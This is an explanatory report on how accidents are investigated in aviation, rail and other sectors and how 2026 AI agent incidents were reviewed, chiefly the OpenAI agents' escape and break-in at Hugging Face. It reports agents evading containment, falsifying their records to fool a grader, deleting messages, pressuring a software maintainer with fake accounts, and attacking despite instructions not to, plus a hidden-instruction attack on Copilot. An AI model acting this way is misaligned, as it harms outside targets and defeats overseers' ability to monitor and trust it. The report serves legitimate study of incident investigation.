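Some countries may not need a new body to investigate AI accidents. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says the Dutch Safety Board must investigate certain accidents in aviation, shipping, industry and rail, and can choose to investigate in other fields. The board recently added digital security to its interests. Sweden and Finland also have investigators for every sector, according to ETSC. An AI accident in one of these countries could get an independent investigation without a new law, as the Tempe crash did in the United States.

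### Why some technologies got an investigator

The most familiar explanation is a disaster with many victims or famous ones. Political scientists call this a focusing event, meaning something sudden and harmful that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concludes that they lead to different kinds of politics. Outrage at the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results.

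Ladbroke Grove and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* fit this explanation well. But Three Mile Island did not lead to an investigation board, and no single great disaster prompted the British army to appoint its first air accident inspector. Other disasters changed the safety rules but not how accidents were investigated. The Armagh crash, for example, led to compulsory brakes. Three Mile Island also led to stricter regulation, which is why *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses it as a guide to how Americans might react to a visible AI accident that fell short of catastrophe. Such an accident could easily lead to new rules for AI companies without leading to an independent investigator.

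Suspicion of the regulator explains more of the cases. In the 1930s Congress thought the Commerce Department's aviation bureau worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Lord Cullen had similar doubts about the Railway Inspectorate. Yet neither the nuclear industry nor banking got a board, even though the Kemeny Commission harshly criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Reserve criticised its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. ETSC warns that proposals for an independent body can meet strong resistance from people who think the existing arrangements work well enough, which is roughly what the nuclear regulator told Congress for a decade.

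Stoop and Kahan give more weight to what the industry needs. An airline goes out of business if passengers lose faith in flying, so it has a reason to want the causes of crashes found and published. Banks are a counterexample, because they depend on public confidence at least as much, but a frank report during a panic could start a run. Nuclear operators needed public confidence too, and they responded by founding INPO, which keeps its evaluations secret.

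The same article lists three conditions as necessary: a state that has to deal with other states, new technology that must work reliably on a large scale, and the separation of technical investigation from judicial inquiry. The first condition suits aircraft, but Britain set up RAIB and HSSIB for largely domestic services. The third is close to the definition of a no-blame investigation, so it explains little about why one appears.

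An identifiable scene and operator make an investigator's job easier, but a lack of them doesn't seem to explain why roads fared so badly. State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* gives the NTSB's average yearly caseload as 1,600 aviation accidents and incidents and 22 highway crashes, yet a road crash has an obvious scene, and the police usually know who was driving. Nuclear plants also have fenced sites and named operators. HSSIB, by contrast, studies risks spread across hundreds of wards.

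The last explanation is that a technology gets an investigator when nobody else already does similar work. Stoop and Kahan think police, insurers and health services left little demand for an independent road investigator. Dutch shipping had a board, founded in 1909, of maritime veterans who policed their own profession, and for several years it avoided a merger into the national transport safety board. The Chemical Safety Board is the exception. Congress created it even though two regulators already investigated chemical accidents, because Congress did not trust them to look beyond violations.

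A disaster seems most likely to have led to an independent investigator when the regulator had played some part in it and the country already had an investigator to copy. Cullen could cite the marine and air branches as models, and the Senate could cite the NTSB. But nuclear power met all those conditions in 1979 and didn't get an independent investigator, and a dozen or so cases, nearly all from two countries, can't support a firm rule.

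### The powers that mattered

ETSC's principles call for access to evidence from anyone relevant, control over publication, confidential witness evidence, a duty on recipients of recommendations to reply, and adequate funding. They don't mention notification, perhaps because a train crash is much harder to hide than a chemical leak or a stolen digital key.

| Power | Who lacked it | What followed |
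|---|---|---|
| Notification | Chemical Safety Board, until 2020 | It relied on the news and a hotline, and had no reliable count of accidents |
| Control of evidence | Cyber Safety Review Board | Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how hackers got its key |
| Compelled testimony | The private firm reviewing Silicon Valley Bank's failure | Several former Federal Reserve employees declined interviews |
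| Publication | INPO | Outsiders cannot check its evaluations of nuclear plants |
| Protected evidence | Chemical Safety Board | Regulators may see what workers told it, which gives workers a reason to hold back |
| Duty to reply | NTSB, until the 1974 Act | The aviation regulator could settle for voluntary changes to the DC-10's cargo door without giving the board its reasons, and a second failure killed 346 people |
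| Secure funding | Chemical Safety Board | It opened seven years after its founding law, and one president has proposed six times to end its funding |

The Dutch Safety Board's *For Safety* (2023) describes what control of evidence can involve. The Board's investigators may demand information, copy data and documents, open packaging and take samples. If they can't do this on the spot, they may take objects away for a short time in exchange for a written receipt.

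Funding and notification attract less argument than subpoenas, but the Chemical Safety Board's history suggests that they matter at least as much.

### How often recipients adopt recommendations

The NTSB's 82% adoption rate has hardly changed in decades. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (NTSB, 2009) shows it between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008. But the present figure covers only recommendations that the board has closed, and closing one usually takes several years.

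Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025 the recipients had satisfied the board on 80 of them, or 43%. Another 69 were still open, and the board had closed 29 after judging the response unacceptable. (The other nine had become irrelevant, or the board had reconsidered them.)

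Responses to safety recommendations varied widely in speed. The aviation regulator took three days to act on an urgent recommendation about open-door passenger flights, banning harnesses that passengers could not release quickly. The board had repeated its request for flight data recorders on smaller commercial aircraft five times, and that request was still open.

On Swedish railways, a recommendation could go unimplemented without anyone openly rejecting it. For *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, Cedergren (2013) read the safety regulator's replies to 105 recommendations, written about six months after each report. The recipients had finished 12% of the recommended actions, started 43% and planned 27%. They planned nothing for the remaining 18%, although the regulator described practically every recommendation as "considered".

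In about half of the cases where a recommendation led to no change, the recipient lacked the power to carry it out. In the rest, the recipient thought the change was unnecessary, often because it believed it was already doing what the investigators wanted. After some carriages rolled away, for example, investigators found that staff had not secured them and did not know the location well. They recommended that the regulator make sure train companies' safety systems checked staff competence. The regulator replied that it always did so. Its officials told Cedergren that investigators sometimes failed to show how the regulator's own work had contributed to an accident.

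An independent investigator may be especially prone to recommending something that nobody has the power to carry out. People with long experience of an industry know what will work, but they may share its blind spots, which outsiders can see.

### Whether accidents became rarer

Even a recommendation that everybody adopts may not prevent an accident. Australia's transport investigator, the ATSB, acknowledged this in a 2023 paper for other investigators, *Determining the Effectiveness of Safety Actions Taken*. It is difficult to show objectively that investigations improve safety unless somebody checks whether the resulting changes reduced the risk.

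Flying became much safer between 1945 and 2004. Stoop and Kahan put the improvement at a factor of 200, measured by deaths per distance travelled by passengers. They call it an "open debate" whether investigations were a main cause, but state a few pages later that investigations led to a significant increase in safety.

In *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*, Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014) looked for a change in the trend in fatal accidents per million departures after the NTSB was created in 1967 and became fully independent in 1975. They used worldwide figures because they could not readily find American ones. The rate had been falling since 1950, and it fell faster before the board existed than after. This doesn't show that the board failed, since the easiest improvements usually come first. Jet engines and radar were also spreading over the same period, and there was no similar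 country without investigators to compare with.

The NTSB investigates few road crashes, yet the American road death rate per mile fell by about 70% over 35 years, according to the NTSB (2007). The board's chairman credited seat belts and changed attitudes to drunk driving. The board had campaigned for some of these changes, but a large fall in deaths doesn't require an independent investigation of every serious accident.

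The more convincing evidence comes from specific changes that probably would not have happened without the NTSB. Vascik and colleagues give the example of turbine disks, the fast-spinning parts inside jet engines. After several disks failed without killing anyone, the NTSB recommended new inspections and the aviation regulator required them. No airline had much reason to pay for extra inspections unless its competitors did too, and without deaths the regulator faced little public pressure to act. The paper concludes that the board very likely made flying safer, mainly where changes were expensive, the public had not noticed the danger, or several companies had to act together.

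The board's influence also depends on who receives its advice. The same board investigates private and airline accidents in the United States, but the accident rate for private flying was about 40 times as high. Private pilots often have less training and fly simpler aircraft, which explains some of the difference. Airlines also have staff whose job is to read the board's reports and change company procedures, while a private pilot may never see the reports.

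## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and who investigated it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. No American agency had the job of finding out why. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have taken the case, but the government had dismissed its outside members eighteen months earlier. OpenAI therefore investigated itself and invited three outside researchers to examine part of the incident.

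### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face shut out the intruders a week before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and those on call advise that the test need not stop |
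| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over a piece of internal software. They take it offline, and hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it suspects an AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its own data |
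| 19 July | A third alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI's staff find Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face says it has already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and the companies realise they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI added details in an update on 28 July and a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline. By the end of August, the incident looked much larger than it had in July. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and some 700 had joined the attack, though members of Congress were still writing about "an AI agent" on 10 August.

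In its report, OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But it did not explain why the staff on call on 27 June thought the test could continue, and it said only that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the importance of the agents' messages in early July. An NTSB investigator would probably have asked the people on call what they knew, who had trained them, and whether anyone had told them what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing those processes separately.

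The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same gap. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'.

OpenAI's lawyers brought in experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI says helped to validate key findings. But readers have to take some of the most important claims on trust. For example, OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the outside researchers had no mandate to check it.

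### Three people, six days

Two of those researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and joined as a contractor for METR. Most of what is publicly known about their terms comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had agreed at the start that the researchers could outline these terms.

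They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They expected to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August, bringing the total to six days.

METR took no fee, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 of credits. The researchers needed the models because many of the *transcripts* (the records of individual agents' runs) were millions of words or word fragments long. Three people could not have read more than a thousand of these in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading.

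GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it. The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant METR could only read what the model had done, without testing why.

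OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period for METR to examine. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier article on investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The others covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and how they worked together.

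All seven questions were about the agents, and none was about the people at OpenAI. The agreement excluded:

- the agents' earlier use of message boards, from May
- their takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat

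The alerts of 27 June and 5 July therefore occurred during the period METR investigated, but its questions did not cover them. If the NTSB had investigated the Tempe crash on these terms, it could have reconstructed what Uber's software detected in the seconds before impact, but could not have asked why Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

### How the investigators got more data

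METR had no power to demand anything, but it ended up with far more evidence than OpenAI first provided. The researchers started their first visit with about 80 transcripts. They asked for more and received about 200, but the full collection of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August the researchers sent OpenAI a list of the data they needed to check whether they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to go ahead without it, provided they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying the data would take too long to assemble. In their second draft, the researchers warned that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack and that they might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share covered at roughly 30%, and invited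 them back to study a much larger set.

The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The researchers discovered only on that third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They would have missed this if the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned.

OpenAI deserves some credit, since it could have published alongside the weaker draft. METR's leverage was its freedom to say what it had not seen. That works on a company that wants a credible report, but one that only wanted a quick report could leave METR's warning in and hope few people read it.

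### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could delete any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the outline of the terms. The private version contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context on how the research model was trained and used.

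As a partial safeguard, METR opened the report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but not what OpenAI removed.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. That part is fairly normal. Under Annex 13, countries with a stake in an air accident comment on the draft report, but they can't delete passages from it.

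METR disclosed in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. RAIB's inspectors don't have this worry, because a train company cannot refuse them entry after a future derailment.

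### Was it independent?

METR thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation. It praised OpenAI for bringing in outside researchers while its own inquiry was under way, sharing unredacted transcripts, and letting staff answer questions during a very busy period. The outside researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Critics mostly objected to the terms of METR's investigation rather than its work within them. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the new details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". In a letter of 2 September, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told OpenAI's chief executive that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the records (Casar, 2026). Richard Blumenthal,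 a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote a letter citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). The formal period was eighteen days, but his description of a single week fits the transcripts.

The critics soon had a good example. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* reported that in late August, two outside researchers searching the internet for other rogue agents found that a group of them had turned a German wiki for web developers into another message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and had left nearly 20,000 posts. OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) described the events as closely parallel to those that led to the Hugging Face attack. One subject that METR's agreement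 excluded was whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

METR's report seems trustworthy about what the agents did. It was more detailed and more alarming than OpenAI's, which suggests that METR wasn't protecting its host. The inquiry was also better than the review Cruise bought from a law firm after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, since METR took no fee and published its terms. But METR's investigators worked under OpenAI's rules, whereas a company that takes part in an NTSB investigation follows the board's. Nobody independent examined why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

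### Letters from Congress

On 10 August, Casar and 28 other House members asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. The signatories included Nanette Barragán, who had proposed the American patient safety board. Their questions covered much of what METR's terms left out, including whether anybody had warned OpenAI, how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and whether any model had left instructions to help later ones escape control (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

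The members also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but they were Democrats in a Republican House, and only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange the testimony (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post, METR's report and the technical reports, and released no logs. Casar called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters it had left open, including whether OpenAI had told the police or any government agency about the incident and what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

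He had sent similar questions to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about its own incidents. Anthropic released no logs either. It also failed to answer most of the questions fully, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

Raw logs might contain working attack methods, stolen passwords or Hugging Face's private data, so there are decent reasons not to publish them. An official investigator could have read them in confidence and published only what mattered, as the NTSB does with cockpit recordings, but the House members could not offer that arrangement.

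Two members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry with 16 questions to be answered by 1 October. He called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). The other member, Richard Blumenthal, asked seven questions to be answered by 24 September. In one, he asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information they requested, and why it had limited the dates.

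Hawley's inquiry had better prospects than the House letter because his party controlled the Senate, whose committees can issue subpoenas. But a senator's letter is only a request. By mid-September, this correspondence was known to have produced partial replies from two companies and no logs. On 26 September the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that the Trump administration had not begun an investigation either (Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*).

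### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic's incidents began when Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking skills, mistakenly left machines running Claude connected to the internet while telling the models that the machines were offline. In three cases the models broke into real organisations, The Record reported. In one, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

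Anthropic reviewed these cases and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It was fairly critical of its own models, concluding that they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. But Anthropic had trained the models, chosen the questions and decided what to publish. It also did not tell Casar how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment over the past year.

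OpenAI and Meta also had incidents in Irregular's tests. One of OpenAI's models got onto the internet through a similar mistake and compromised a website that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular published its own review, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and promised a paper on how to run such tests securely. An independent investigator could have examined all these cases together and asked why three of the world's largest AI developers had relied on a tester whose environments were not properly isolated. But each company described only its own part, and Irregular reviewed its own mistakes while the developers remained its customers.

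The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had to investigate itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its tests. A Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters for the test. If those choices contributed to the incident, AISI was judging its own decisions, much as the Railway Inspectorate did after the Tay Bridge collapsed.

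In other ways the institute came closer to a proper investigation than anyone else. It is a public body, it had no commercial reason to protect Anthropic, and it could run the model again. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unconnected person. Anthropic published a separate assessment of the incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers could compare reviews by two organisations that risked embarrassment over different things, a little like the rival parties in an air crash investigation.

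In October, agents in an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three such events and reports that the agents reached no private data. As the target, Epoch AI had little reason to play the incident down. But a target can see only what arrives at its own website, and it needs the evaluator's help to learn what the agents were told to do.

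Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, looked for cases itself. Its *Incident Investigations* collects agent activity that volunteers found on the public internet. In one post from October, agents had tried to get around website restrictions while taking benchmark tests, apparently without success. In another, the volunteers described a strange pattern of newspaper searches but could not identify the model or who was running it.

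None of these reviewers could compel anyone to give evidence. They differed on the other features of an independent investigation.

| Reviewer | Separate from whoever ran the agents? | Who set the scope? | Main source of evidence | Who controlled publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | OpenAI | Its own systems | OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood | Yes, but present by invitation | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed the questions | What OpenAI supplied | METR, after OpenAI's deletions |
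| Anthropic | No | Anthropic | Its own records | Anthropic |
| Irregular | No | Irregular | Its own tests | Irregular |
| AISI | No, but separate from the model's developer | AISI | Its own test and replays | AISI |
| Epoch AI | Yes, as the target | Epoch AI | Activity on its own website | Epoch AI |
| Transluce | Yes | Transluce | The public internet | Transluce |

The reviewers most clearly independent of the companies had the least access to evidence. METR came closest to having both independence and access, but only because OpenAI let it see the evidence.

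A permanent investigator could not have examined every incident. Marcus relayed an Axios report that AI companies had had tens of thousands of them, most with no known harm outside the companies. RAIB also investigates only a small share of the incidents reported to it, but its own inspectors choose which ones. In 2026 the company whose agents had caused an AI incident usually made that choice.

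## The data an AI investigator would need

A plane crash investigator knows roughly what to ask for: the recorders, the wreckage, the maintenance records and the people who worked on the aircraft. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a similar list for AI agents. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes during the run, such as overlooking a warning, and they arise from the other two kinds of factors.

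Public accounts of AI incidents seldom contain enough evidence to distinguish between possible causes. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices left out the evidence needed to tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway.

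### What each item would show

Suppose a bookkeeping firm asks an AI agent to free up space on a full server before six o'clock, and the agent deletes a client's tax records and their only backup.

| Evidence | What it could tell an investigator |
|---|---|
| Transcript with chain of thought | What the agent did, in what order, and how it reasoned before each step |
| Tool and network logs | Whether the transcript matches what happened on the server, and what else the agent reached |
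| Exact model version | Whether the developer had recently changed the model, and which one to run again |
| System instructions and surrounding software | Whether somebody had instructed the agent not to ask questions, or a program had cut off a warning before it reached the model |
| Safeguard settings | Whether a block on deleting backups existed, and whether it was on |
| Training environments and data | Whether training had rewarded finishing a task at any cost |
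| Earlier similar events | Whether the same agent had deleted other firms' backups |
| Staff interviews | Who gave the agent permission to delete backups, and what they knew about the risk |

Developers place system instructions ahead of every conversation, and users rarely see them. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system instructions, so the users' messages would not have explained it.

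An investigator would need to know the exact version of the model, because developers change models without renaming them. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each beneficial when viewed alone, had combined to cause the problem. Someone who tested GPT-4o a few months later might not have been testing the same version.

An investigator would need the safeguard settings to tell which protections failed and which were never on. Anthropic checked its newer safeguards against the three 2026 break-ins it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three, but Anthropic had run the tests without such filters. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

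Training records might explain some of what happened at Hugging Face. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, which could be why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. METR's terms did not allow it to find out whether this training was the reason.

An investigator needs good records of earlier incidents to tell whether a new one is part of a pattern. With help from several companies, METR had already documented 44 cases at those companies of agents acting against their users' intentions. Wei and Heim (2025) say in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to learn from them.

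Companies could hand over the data in stages. Ezell and colleagues suggest that a first report should give the exact version, the tools the agent had, links to public documentation and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete logs and training records in case an investigator asked for them.

### What METR asked for

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published its own view of what outsiders would need to find the root cause of such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the requirements:

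- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked
- interviews with staff
- the ability to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar behaviour occurred during training
- ideally, ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes

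METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI it got interviews and most of the transcripts, but little else on the list. Anthropic later agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and wide access to transcripts and employees.

### Running the accident again

The engineers who tested a second Comet in a water tank could not fly the first one again. An AI investigator can come much closer to replaying an accident. With the same model, instructions and tools, they can restart an agent from just before things went wrong, change one detail and see what happens, as many times as their budget allows.

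In the bookkeeping example, the system instructions turn out to include the line "Complete the task without asking the user questions." The investigators run the job 100 times under each of four conditions, on a copy of the server. (The numbers are invented.)

| Condition | Runs in which the agent deleted the only backup |
|---|---|
| Everything as on the day | 30 of 100 |
| The line about questions removed | 6 of 100 |
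| The line kept, with a block on deleting backups switched on | 0 of 100, though the agent tried in 31 |
| The line kept, with the developer's previous model | 8 of 100 |

The runs in the first two rows differ only by one line of text, so that line almost certainly caused the difference in deletions. If it had no effect, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts. The true effect is probably between 14 and 34 percentage points. With only ten runs of each kind, the investigators might have seen three deletions against one, which could easily be chance.

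The line probably also caused the deletion on the day itself. About 24 of the 30 deletions would not have happened without it, so the odds that it was decisive are roughly four to one. But removing the line would not be enough to solve the firm's problem, because the agent still deleted the backup six times without it. The block prevented every deletion but did not make the agent any less likely to try.

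The last row suggests that something in the new model's training made it respond worse to the same line, but doesn't show what. The developer may have changed the practice tasks, the human feedback and the learning method all at once, and reruns can't separate their effects. The reruns also don't show what the new model had learned. Its training may have taught it that finishing matters more than anything else, or only to follow instructions more literally. To find out, the investigators would have to look for training tasks that rewarded either habit, ask the developer to train a copy without them and repeat the 100 runs. For a large model, that could be extremely expensive.

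### What real reruns have found

A single transcript can make a behaviour look much more common or much rarer than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. If every run had the same chance of such actions, an investigator who repeated the test five times would have seen none about 31% of the time.

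Reruns also changed the account of one of Anthropic's own incidents. An internal research model had broken into outside systems, then stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on attacking in most runs, so the original stop was less reassuring than it had looked. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic gave it clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

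*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed its incident. On long tasks, the model works from summaries of what it has already done. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the replies from outside websites, so nothing reached the internet.

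With all 16 details included, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%. Yet when they stopped the task and asked the model directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. An investigator who only questioned the model would have expected it to behave much better than it did.

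Some models can tell when they are in a simulation, which makes a replay harder to trust than the tank test of the Comet's fuselage. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs of a related AISI test that the results it was getting were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of the replays because they could not have trusted the findings. The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the related test, but they were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement was real.

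Replays would probably work less well for the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of messages among hundreds of agents over several days. Investigators could restart one agent fairly easily, but restarting all of them would be expensive, and the agents might soon behave quite differently from how they did in the attack.

None of this is possible unless somebody keeps the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, along with its settings, the surrounding software and the state of the tools. An official investigator would want the power to have a model run again in isolation, even one that has been locked away, such as the model that attacked Hugging Face. Letting copies of the weights leave the developer's premises would create a security risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised access there or through a special interface.

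### More than anyone can read

A cockpit recorder holds at most 25 hours of sound, and a few people can listen to all of it. At OpenAI, the agents' main message board alone yielded more than 70,000 messages and files, on top of the transcripts. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and narrowed these to 9.2 million with a simple scan for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

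Humans can't do this work unaided, and AI readers make odd mistakes. METR's AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocuous label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The readers were copies of a model that had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

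The best defence METR found was to check samples. It picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where each was written. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, which is good evidence that OpenAI had not left out many of the agents involved. An official investigator could also have a rival developer's models read the transcripts and compare their answers. Those models would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones.

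### Records that agents can change

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agent had deliberately altered some entries to misrepresent what it had done and fool an automated grader. Every alteration that METR found was a small and fairly obvious test. Thorough falsifications might leave no trace, but METR thought that if any had occurred, it would also have seen some partly successful attempts.

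Other evidence was missing for more ordinary reasons. On 6 July, while dealing with the agents' earlier intrusion, OpenAI replaced the software the agents had been using as a message board, which erased the messages on it. Nobody yet knew that an attack on Hugging Face would follow. OpenAI copied the later messages on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control of the system that they could probably have deleted some. METR saw agents try to delete messages but did not see any succeed.

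The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent looked up the time. OpenAI recovered the exact times of 20 actions to check the method. An aircraft's flight recorder logs such times automatically.

A second set of records, out of the agents' reach, would help with most of these problems, as Volvo's records did after the Tempe crash. These might be network logs kept on a separate system, or the records of the company the agents broke into.

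### How far to trust the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is closer to a witness statement than to a cockpit recording of its reasoning. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

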